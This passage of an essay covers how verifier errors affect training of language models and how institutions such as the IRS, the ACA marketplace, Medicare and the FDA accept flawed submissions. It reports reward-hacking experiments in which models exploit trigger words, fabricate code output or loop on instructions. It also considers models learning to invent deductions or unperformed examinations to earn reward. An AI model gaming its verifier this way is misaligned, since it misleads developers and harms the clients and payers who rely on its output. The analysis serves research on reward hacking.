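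Exploitable false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100 per cent by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy reached a plateau. It also levelled off when the word "Certainly" triggered false acceptances. The models began their answers with the word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but further improvement earned no extra reward. Qwen probably learned less before its plateau than the table suggests, because the untrained model already scored 53.3 per cent when the researchers made its sampling less random.

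Rewarding the word "python" caused accuracy to collapse. The models replaced their usual working with Python-like code, rather than just adding the word, and then made up a number as the code's output. This almost never gave the right answer, while their usual working sometimes had.

The same three outcomes appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds and in a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

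### How a low error rate can end in collapse

A verifier's initial false-acceptance rate partly depends on how often the model uses the trigger. Suppose the trigger is the word "python", and 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers contain it. If the verifier makes no other errors, its false-acceptance rate is 5 per cent and its $J$ is 0.95, close to perfect. But an answer containing the word always earns a reward, while an ordinary attempt at the start of training earns one only about a fifth of the time. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-acceptance rate.

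Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the trigger was at the start and on the quality of the answers that came with it. They measured that quality with what they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is the average advantage that an accurate verifier would have given to the answers containing $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

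$S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$ under the accurate verifier. A negative value means answers containing the trigger tend to be worse than average. The researchers then trained OLMo dozens of times, using a different three-token phrase as the trigger each time. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
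|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions endlessly without answering. "To the result" appears naturally in explanations of sums, so the model could earn the false reward and still do the arithmetic. "Add the first" was rarer, but it spread along with the correct working in which it tended to occur. "Let me verify" was rare and associated with worse answers. The model stopped using it before it could spread, and accuracy ended close to the level of clean training.

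The total number of false acceptances did not reliably predict how much they harmed training. In one comparison, the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer was changed to accept them on one side only. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided margin probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

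A model's starting habits also affect how it responds to verifier errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task and learned as if the verifier were accurate. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss rule, which had caused only plateaus in the other models.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not end in complete collapse. Qwen got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and learning was only slightly slower than with an accurate verifier.

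Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That cannot be the full explanation, because the measure uses the accurate verifier's rewards, so it does not depend on how often the broken one responds to the trigger. A more likely reason is that doing the arithmetic soon earned more reward than using the trigger. A trigger that works half the time earns more than arithmetic that is right a fifth of the time, but less than arithmetic that is right nine times in ten. The models improved quickly, so use of the trigger may have had little time to spread before arithmetic earned more.

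This comparison also explains why training could favor the "python" trigger even though the verifier accepted every correct answer. A policy can choose an honest method without being able to ensure that its answer is correct, and many honest attempts failed and received no reward. By the same reasoning, policies should be most likely to learn to exploit verifier errors on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail.

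### Errors that nobody planted

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false acceptances that already existed in the tests for MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang registered the main predictions and the analysis before collecting the data, then trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and five rewarded it for passing the extra ones. Each run lasted 400 steps.

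The original tests were lenient and inflated training rewards by 8.37 points, but they did no measurable harm to the models' ability. On problems outside the training set, models trained on those tests were only 0.20 points less accurate, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last.

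Zhang also found no increase in false acceptances in two other model families, even after training them for 800 steps, but this longer test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them.

Zhang classified all 2,821 apparent false acceptances from the first model and confirmed that 47.6 per cent, more than 1,300, were wrong programs that the original tests had rewarded. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits, so some of them were not false acceptances.

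These rewards probably did little harm because the wrong programs had no common trick. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the problem with the most persistent false acceptances, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. A model rewarded for a wrong list-sorting program that passes three weak tests learns nothing about how to get a wrong program through the tests for another problem. This fits the earlier result from *Wrong the Same Way*, where reward hacking increased as more prompts shared the same wrong answer.

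Zhang's results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems. A stronger model might work out which cases short sets of tests tend to omit, and write programs that handle only the cases likely to be tested. The results are also uncertain for unseen problems of the kind that had the weakest original tests. On these, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but a model from another family did 1.4 points better.

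### How the results fit together

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, so the errors had no pattern for the policy to find. Zhang's models received rewards for wrong programs, but these were scattered across problems, and no single habit would have earned rewards on all of them. Egashira and colleagues planted triggers that worked on every problem, and their models learned to produce many of them.

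Ordinary verifiers also contain such triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge, studied by Zhao and colleagues, that accepted certain generic opening phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

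Errors can also be consistent without being exploitable. Zhu and Kang studied an answer key whose false answers came from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Accuracy declined steadily as the error rate rose, but it did not collapse.

The weakness of this account is that researchers usually learn whether an error is exploitable by watching a model exploit it. Gupta and Joshi class Zhang's test errors as errors the policy could not exploit, but the evidence is only that three small models did not exploit them in 400 to 800 steps. They also point out that Rad and colleagues' theory has no counterpart for exploitable errors, so nobody can yet calculate in advance which errors will spread. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of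 the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Applying the results to institutions

These experiments all used automatic verifiers, mostly on mathematics and programming, so applying their results to institutions is an inference. Institutions probably make both random and exploitable errors. A tired examiner who overlooks a false figure makes a nearly random error. Software that never checks claimed gifts against the charity's records makes the same error every time, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit that error.

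If so, disagreement between two panels, which is already a poor guide to false acceptance, may also be a poor warning sign for training, because it mostly reflects random errors, which do the least lasting harm.

Variation between examiners may offer some protection. An invented expense that convinces only half of them resembles the trigger that worked half the time, which the models did not use. But in that task honest work came to succeed about nine times in ten, whereas a selective journal or grant agency refuses most of the sound work it receives. If it accepted a fifth of honest submissions and half of those using a particular trick, $J$ for that trick would be −0.3, and training would favour the trick even though it often failed.

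A simulated examiner could remove the protection altogether. A model trained on many past decisions tends to average out the examiners' random lapses, but it keeps the errors they share and adds some of its own, as the chatbot predictor did when it gave high scores to affectionate farewells. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same text, a trick that fooled half of the real examiners might fool it every time.

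## Tax returns, benefit applications and medical claims

Tax authorities, benefit agencies and public health insurers receive too many submissions to examine each one before they pay. They check a few details, accept the submission or pay the claim, and later examine a small share more closely. The IRS received 177 million individual and business returns in the 2026 filing season and paid $296 billion in refunds, according to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026).

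### What the IRS checks before accepting a return

When an electronic return arrives, a series of programs checks its validity and consistency, according to the IRS manual for e-file staff (IRS, 2025). Many of these checks concern the filer's identity. For example, the IRS compares the Social Security number with the first four letters of the surname (TaxSlayer, *What happens to my return once I E File*).

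The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Return Processing* (2024) lists the five most common grounds for rejecting individual returns for tax year 2023. The Service is an independent office within the IRS.

| Reason for rejection | Taxpayers affected |
|---|---|
| Last year's income or PIN does not match IRS records | 3.5 million |
| The form for the health insurance tax credit is missing, with no explanation | 2.9 million |
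| The identity-protection PIN is invalid | 2.0 million |
| The IRS has already accepted a return with the same taxpayer number | 2.0 million |
| The name does not match IRS records | 1.2 million |

Only the missing form concerns the tax itself, and attaching a form doesn't make its figures right. The IRS has no correct return to compare with the one it receives. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agency doesn't maintain a tax engine, which is software that calculates a whole return from a taxpayer's details.

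In fiscal year 2024, the IRS rejected electronic returns from nearly 18 million taxpayers. About 13 million of them later had an electronic return accepted, while the other 4.9 million filed on paper or not at all. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects that many rejected returns are legally valid, so the initial check wrongly rejects some returns and wrongly accepts others.

Historically, if two people claimed the same dependent, the IRS accepted whichever electronic return arrived first and rejected the other, even if the second filer was entitled to the claim. A model rewarded for acceptance under that rule could have learned to file early. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *E-Filing Barriers* reports that the IRS has declined to accept imperfect returns and sort out the problems later, arguing that its rules keep out fraudulent and duplicate filings.

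The IRS also accepts some returns in which its software has already found an error. Procedurally Taxing's *TIGTA Audit Flags Inconsistency in IRS Treatment of E-filed Returns* describes a finding by the Treasury's inspector general for tax that the IRS rejects some returns with a missing form but accepts others and passes them to an employee for correction. For some errors, the employee writes to the taxpayer, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply within 40 business days, the IRS often processes the return anyway.

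### Matching and audits after acceptance

In 2026, the IRS took 13 days on average to pay refunds by direct deposit and paid nine out of ten within 21 days, according to GAO. Some of the documents that could expose a wrong return can arrive after the refund is paid. Employers must report wages by the end of January, but banks and brokers that report electronically generally have until the end of March.

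The IRS later matches these documents against returns by computer and writes to taxpayers whose figures disagree. Matching works well for catching income from a forgotten bank account or a second job, but it cannot check a claim that no third party reports. Charities don't routinely tell the IRS who gave them cash, so the invented gift in the earlier example would pass matching too. A self-employed decorator's invented purchase of supplies would also pass.

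Normally only an audit would expose such a claim, and audits are rare. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the IRS had audited 0.40 per cent of individual returns for tax years 2014 to 2022, or one in 250, according to its statistical yearbook. In fiscal year 2024 it closed about 505,500 audits of all kinds and recommended $29 billion in additional tax. The IRS picks most returns for audit because something about them looks wrong, so an ordinary-looking return is probably less likely than average to be audited.

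A wrong return can also stand permanently if the IRS doesn't challenge it in time. The IRS generally has three years from filing to demand more tax, or six if the taxpayer left out income worth more than a quarter of the amount reported. Only fraud and failure to file have no time limit. A developer who counted returns as correct after a year without a challenge would therefore reward many wrong ones. The fines that worry human taxpayers would affect the model only if the developer included them in the reward.

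### How much wrong reporting gets through

The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and businesses owe for a year and the tax they pay on time. In October 2024, the IRS projected a gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022 and expected to recover about $90 billion of it. Under-reporting on returns filed on time accounted for $539 billion. The rest came from people who didn't file, or who reported what they owed and didn't pay it.

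Random audits show which kinds of income go unreported. In its estimates for 2014 to 2016, the IRS groups income by how much information third parties report about it.

| Information the IRS receives | Example | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and tax withheld by the payer | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, but no withholding | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Partial reports | Capital gains | 15% |
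| Little or nothing | Profits of the self-employed | 55% |

These are shares of income, not of returns, so they aren't false-acceptance rates. Some of the difference comes from honest mistakes, since a self-employed person has to keep accounts while an employee mostly copies figures from a form. But honest mistakes alone don't easily explain a jump from 1 to 55 per cent. People seem to misreport far more when the IRS has no other records to check their income against.

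The 55 per cent figure depends heavily on the statistical correction for what examiners miss, and that correction is probably too small for offshore accounts and large partnerships.

### The Employee Retention Credit

The tax gap comes from millions of separate decisions by taxpayers, whereas an industry formed around one weak check in the Employee Retention Credit and filed claims in bulk.

Congress created the Employee Retention Credit in March 2020 to help employers keep staff during the pandemic. A business could qualify if a government order had suspended its operations or if its revenue had fallen far enough, and the credit was worth up to $26,000 per employee over 2020 and 2021. Employers could claim it long afterwards by amending old payroll returns, which showed wages but not whether a government order had suspended the business. Marketing firms advertised the credit widely and often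 took a percentage of the payment, so they profited from accepted claims whether or not the client qualified.

The IRS had received about 3.6 million claims by September 2023, when it stopped processing new ones. It then analysed more than a million waiting claims, worth about $86 billion. In June 2024, it reported that 10 to 20 per cent showed clear signs of error, 60 to 70 per cent carried an unacceptable level of risk, and 10 to 20 per cent looked low-risk.

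These are risk assessments of claims the IRS had not audited. They also describe claims still pending after the marketing peaked. Claims the IRS had already paid, especially the early ones, may have been better. Still, anyone who had measured the false-acceptance rate among the first applicants would have learned little about later claims.

The later, stricter review also made mistakes. In the summer of 2024, the IRS refused about 28,000 claims, then acknowledged that some of the refusals might be wrong, although it thought more than 90 per cent were valid. In July 2025, Congress barred payment of outstanding claims for the second half of 2021 that employers had filed after 31 January 2024. The cut-off stopped false claims but also denied the credit to late filers who had qualified for it.

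### Invented applicants for health insurance

The federal health insurance marketplace also pays before it has finished checking. It sells private insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and the government pays part of the premium directly to the insurer for people who qualify. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the marketplace, estimated these subsidies at nearly $124 billion for 2024.

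In GAO's covert tests, the marketplace approved four invented people for 2024, all with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. Two applied through the marketplace's website and failed its online identity check, as GAO expected. They then sent in forged identity documents, and the marketplace let them continue. The other two applied through insurance brokers, whose software flagged the numbers as unverified. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through.

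The marketplace asked for more documents in some cases, but GAO had applied in October, so the deadlines fell after the insurance year ended. GAO sent almost none of the documents, and the subsidies continued. The marketplace notified one applicant that it had verified his income from documents, although GAO had sent none about income.

The tests for 2025 covered a longer period, which gave the marketplace more time to check applicants. GAO used 20 invented applicants, including the original four, and dropped one when a broker stopped replying. The marketplace approved the other 19. It later cancelled one applicant's cover for failure to prove citizenship, but the remaining 18 still had cover in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

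GAO's warning against generalising to everyone enrolled also applies to the 2025 tests, since most applicants are real people with real Social Security numbers. But GAO got similar results in tests for 2014 to 2016, so the weakness looks like a lasting, exploitable error rather than a series of careless decisions. A final report might show what happened to the 18 by the end of the year, but GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still described the investigation as ongoing.

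Tax filing is supposed to provide another check, when enrollees compare the subsidy they received with the one they were due. GAO found no evidence of this comparison for more than $21 billion of subsidies for 2023, about 32 per cent of the total for enrollees who had given a Social Security number. Some of that money went to people who qualified but didn't file. The check also misses invented applicants like those in GAO's tests, because they never file a tax return.

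The marketplace lets people enrol with a Social Security number that is already in use, because otherwise an identity thief could lock out the number's real owner. This can look like a weakness, since in 2023 one number was used for more than 125 insurance policies with a combined 71 years of cover.

### Brokers who earn commission on enrolment

Insurers pay brokers for the customers they enrol, which rewards brokers for acceptance much as a developer might reward a model. Some brokers have responded by enrolling people or switching their plans without their knowledge. GAO found at least 30,000 applications with likely unauthorised changes in 2023 and at least 160,000 in 2024. It counted only applications that three or more brokers had altered for the same starting date, so it would have missed changes made by a broker acting alone.

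According to GAO, complaints in which CMS confirmed unauthorised enrolments or switches more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. CMS checks that brokers are licensed, but a licence doesn't show that a customer agreed. It introduced stronger consent procedures in 2024, but brokers didn't always have to use them, and CMS did little to confirm that the person giving consent was the customer. GAO recommended controls such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer, which some state marketplaces already use.

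On 31 August 2026, CMS cancelled about 315,000 enrolments covering more than 760,000 people, saying it had confirmed they were unauthorised. Appleby (2026) reports in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* that not all of them were. Insurance industry sources told Appleby that CMS had reinstated a small number of people, and more may come forward when they try to use their insurance and find it gone. CMS is reviewing another 419,000 sign-ups and has asked insurers to report who doesn't respond to their messages. Those reports will include real customers who throw the letters away unopened, as well as invented ones.

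### Medical claims and AI documentation

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and some disabled people, generally pays a doctor's claim without first reading the patient's record. Each year CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, draws a random sample of claims, requests the records behind them and estimates how much it paid improperly. For traditional Medicare, the estimate was about 6.6 per cent of payments in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $29 billion, down from 7.7 per cent a year earlier.

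"Improper" here means that a payment didn't meet Medicare's rules, or that the records didn't show that it did. Missing or insufficient paperwork has long been the largest category. If a doctor treats a patient properly but leaves out a required signature, the whole payment can count as improper. The rate therefore includes many payments for honest work, and it may leave out well-documented fraud, such as an invented visit with convincing notes.

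Many doctors now use AI software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and some products also suggest billing codes. Better notes should reduce the improper-payment rate even if treatment doesn't change. A model trained to produce notes that pass review would also reduce the rate if it learned to add examinations that never took place.

Fuller notes can also raise the bill, since Medicare pays more for a complex visit than for a simple one. It also pays private Medicare plans more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported in 2025 that after it adopted such software, its doctors' billable work rose by about 11 per cent and the number of serious diagnoses recorded per visit rose by about 14 per cent.

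Defenders of these tools reply that busy doctors leave things out of their notes, so the software records care that doctors used to give without charging for it. That is plausible, and would make the higher bills more accurate than the old ones. But the billing figures would look the same if the software were exaggerating ordinary work. An insurer could check for exaggeration by comparing a random sample of the notes with recordings of the appointments. The share of claims that insurers refuse is much weaker evidence, because they can also approve exaggerated claims if the notes are written well enough.

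### How accurately models prepare tax returns

In July 2025, the leading models were poor at calculating tax. Bock and colleagues gave four of them complete information for 51 fairly simple federal returns and asked them to work out the tax without special software. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every important line right on 32 per cent of returns, or 52 per cent when the researchers allowed an error of up to $5 on each line.

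Many of the small errors occurred because the models often calculated tax from the percentage rates instead of looking it up in a printed table, as the IRS requires for incomes below $100,000. In one case, Claude Opus 4 arrived at $2,789 when the table gave $2,792. The models also made larger mistakes, such as misjudging who qualified for a credit or filling in a form with the wrong lines.

Models have since improved a lot. DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests them on 55 invented cases for tax year 2025, which together cover 63 tax issues. The correct returns come from a system of 3,142 rules, each tied to an official source and checked by an accountant. The models have a workbook and a library of IRS guidance. The case files leave out some facts, so a model has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer.

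Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right most often, in 81.8 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the stricter measure, getting every key entry right in 64.0 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the models had more help and a harder task.

Corporate tax is harder still. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, asks the kind of research questions that a company's tax department handles. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 77.6 per cent when partial answers earned credit, but only 49.2 per cent of its answers met every requirement. The models also shared some mistakes. On a published question about state taxes, 11 of 18 models missed the same essential point, about partners who receive tax credits from more than one business. A firm that used one model to check another's work could easily miss an error like that.

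### Which of these errors the filing checks would catch

The IRS is best at catching errors that are visible in the return. A return that claims the health insurance credit without the required form would probably fail the first check. The $3 mistake from the tax table would be easy to find soon afterwards, because the return contains both the taxable income and the filing status. But according to TurboTax, the IRS looks for mathematical errors after accepting a return, so a model rewarded for acceptance might still get its reward despite this mistake.

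The IRS would catch some of the remaining errors by matching tax returns against reports from third parties. If a model left out interest paid by a bank, the IRS could find the omission by comparing the return with the bank's report. A wrong subsidy figure on the health insurance form would conflict with the marketplace's report to the IRS.

Mistakes about a client's circumstances are much more likely to go uncorrected. A parent's right to some credits depends on where a child lived, and the IRS may have no record of that unless someone else claims the same child. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. The IRS can check the arithmetic of that deduction, but the return doesn't show whether an insurer had already reimbursed the bill. A model that never asks a client about cash earnings can also produce a consistent return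 that leaves them out.

The checks are also weak when the mistake costs the client money. If a model overlooks a deduction, the IRS will usually accept the return and keep the extra tax. A model could therefore have a high acceptance rate while regularly making its clients overpay.

Rewarding a model only for electronic acceptance would do little to encourage invented deductions, because an honest return with the right names and forms is accepted too. It would mostly teach the model to get those details right, and would do almost nothing to correct its mistakes about tax. Invented deductions become a greater risk if the developer also rewards larger refunds, or keeps the version of the model that clients like best. Returns with invented deductions would then score higher than honest ones, and electronic acceptance would do little to prevent them.

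## Drug, device and product approval

A product regulator mostly judges evidence that the applicant has produced. A drug company, for example, designs, funds and reports its own trials, and the regulator compares the results with a standard it published in advance. The applicant therefore knows what it has to show and has much say in how to show it.

### What the threshold for drugs means

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the FDA must find that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence usually comes from trials that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. Some patients get better by chance, so a useless drug sometimes comes out ahead. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft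 of its revised advice to companies, describes the usual test, which limits a useless drug's chance of passing to 2.5 per cent. Statisticians often call it a 5 per cent test, because they add the equal chance that a useless drug looks harmful.

If the trial is sound and nothing else affects the decision, the false-acceptance rate for useless drugs is 2.5 per cent. The share of approved drugs that are useless can be much higher if most drugs that companies test don't work. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and a test that passes 5 per cent of the ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of the effective ones. Out of 2,100 drugs, the test passes 100 of the 2,000 that don't work and 80 of the 100 that do, so 56 per cent of the approved drugs don't work.

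Requiring a second trial greatly reduces this problem. At the 2.5 per cent threshold, a useless drug succeeds in both trials only about 6 times in 10,000. With the same 2,100 drugs, 38 per cent of those approved after one trial would be ineffective, compared with about 2 per cent of those approved after two. However, the second trial also increases the share of effective drugs that fail from 20 to 36 per cent.

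The threshold also affects which drugs companies test. Bates and colleagues used three simplified versions of the FDA's rules to calculate how much a company could expect to earn by spending $50 million on trials of a drug it knew to be useless.

| Rule for approval | Chance of approval for a useless drug | Average result if approval earns $1 billion | Average result if approval earns $10 billion |
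|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million |
| Strong success in one trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, although Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Companies also rarely know for certain that a drug is useless. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies whose products range from poor to very good, and show that a looser threshold makes it worthwhile to test less effective ones. In their model, a company whose product is worse than existing ones does best by running the smallest trial allowed, because a small trial costs less and leaves more to luck.

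### One trial or two

In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally require one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that a second trial mainly guards against luck. That protection matters most when companies test inert substances, but companies now know much more about how a drug works before they test it. Prasad and Makary add that a second trial is no protection if both trials compare the drug with a poor treatment or use a dubious measure of success.

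The second argument is right, and it reflects the difference between random and exploitable errors. Repeating a trial reduces random errors, such as a lucky result. But if a company compares its drug with an outdated treatment, the drug will look good however often the company repeats the trial. In draft advice, the FDA treats success in two different trials as potentially more persuasive than success in two identical ones, because identical trials can share a hidden flaw.

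The first argument depends on which drugs companies test. If half of them worked, only 3 per cent of the drugs approved on a single trial at the usual threshold would be ineffective. However, Prasad and Makary expect drug development to surge after the change, and if Hossain and colleagues are right, a lower standard will attract weaker candidates. The draft guidance, published in June 2026, partly allows for this. The FDA may demand a stronger result when it had little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. It may also accept a weaker one for a grave disease with no good treatment, where delaying an effective drug does more harm. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), suggests that companies ask the FDA for examples of when it would do either.

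### Surrogate outcomes

A drug can pass a well-run trial and still do nothing that patients would notice, if the trial measures the wrong thing. A surrogate outcome is a measure, such as a blood test or a scan, that stands in for something patients care about, such as living longer. Surrogates give results sooner, and since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

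Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*). The usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. The original trial relied on response rate in 84 per cent of cases, and 69 per cent of the trials had no comparison group. But such surrogates are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life. A tumour may shrink and soon grow back, or the side effects may cancel out the gain.

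*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* covers 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, each for a particular drug and use. Of these, 46 were more than five years old. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were still awaiting a decision. For 20 of the 46 (43 per cent), further trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine approvals without evidence of either benefit.

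The other 57 per cent were not all false acceptances. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse.

Regular approval is not a much better guide to benefit. Tibau and colleagues found that only a third of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a gain in survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. One reason is that many confirmatory trials use surrogates too. A developer who held back a model's reward until the FDA converted an accelerated approval to a regular one would typically wait about three years, and might still be rewarding an effect on tumour size.

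### Why a withdrawn drug may have deserved approval

The FDA grants accelerated approval knowing that some of the drugs may not work. If it approves ten drugs for a fatal cancer and each has a 60 per cent chance of working, it should expect about four to fail. Those failures wouldn't show that it had misjudged the evidence, and waiting for certainty would have kept the other six from patients for years. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that the drug's effect on deaths later appeared in national statistics.

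Naci and colleagues estimated what accelerated approval achieved for about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs under 90 such approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 45 per cent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it had been shown to prolong life, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, 68 per cent of them from three approvals, and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

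A few large successes can therefore justify many failures, but the results don't show that the FDA needed to approve all the drugs that failed. A developer who penalised a model for every drug that was later withdrawn would teach it to avoid promising but uncertain drugs, including some that would have saved many lives.

Slow withdrawals are easier to criticise. In the United States, 23 cancer drug approvals based on trials without a comparison group were later withdrawn, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The approvals lasted five years on average, and one lasted ten.

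### Devices cleared by similarity

The FDA clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not to test it on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so a series of devices can reach the market, each based on the one before, without evidence from patients. A regulator can therefore follow the rule correctly and still clear a device that doesn't help patients.

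*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* shows that manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices by the time of authorisation, and stated that they had done none for a quarter. Most of the studies looked back at existing data, and only 2 per cent involved randomised trials.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after allowing for company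 type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

A later analysis makes the link between clinical testing and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one. The difference between product types was larger, with recall rates of 12.1 per cent for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent for software alone. After adjusting for product type and other differences, the researchers estimated a typical device's risk of recall in its first year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlapped almost completely.

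A low recall rate is also weak evidence that a device works. If a program misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would, the hospital may never notice. Manufacturers are even less likely to recall a device merely because it makes no difference to patients.

### Energy Star's invented products

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test of the program, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy then ran. Investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist, giving each one figures that met the requirements. The program certified 15 of the products, refused two, and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

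One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". An automated system let it through because its energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials said probably nobody had read the description. Energy Star did question a dehumidifier that claimed to be 20 per cent more efficient than any similar product on its list. The investigators replied by email that the figure was right, and Energy Star certified the dehumidifier.

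Four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent body. Energy Star followed up on this requirement for two of them, a fan and a light bulb, and refused both. It accepted the applicant's word that the third, an air cleaner, met a safety standard, and it gave no answer on the fourth, a string of lights. It refused none of the 16 products that didn't need independent verification.

Like other covert tests, this one doesn't show how many real products carried false figures. *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* (Graham) reports that, according to one investigator, the team moved on to odder products after ordinary ones had passed easily. Energy Star also relied on checks after certification, including complaints from competitors who tested each other's products, and GAO did not examine how well those checks worked.

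The two agencies were already planning stricter screening and told GAO that approved laboratories would begin testing products in most categories before certification. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme overhauled its standards and certification process after the embarrassment.

Laboratory tests would stop fictitious products, because the applicant would have no product to send. They are less effective against a real product that behaves differently in the laboratory. GAO noted earlier investigators' finding that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results.

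### Volkswagen and the known test

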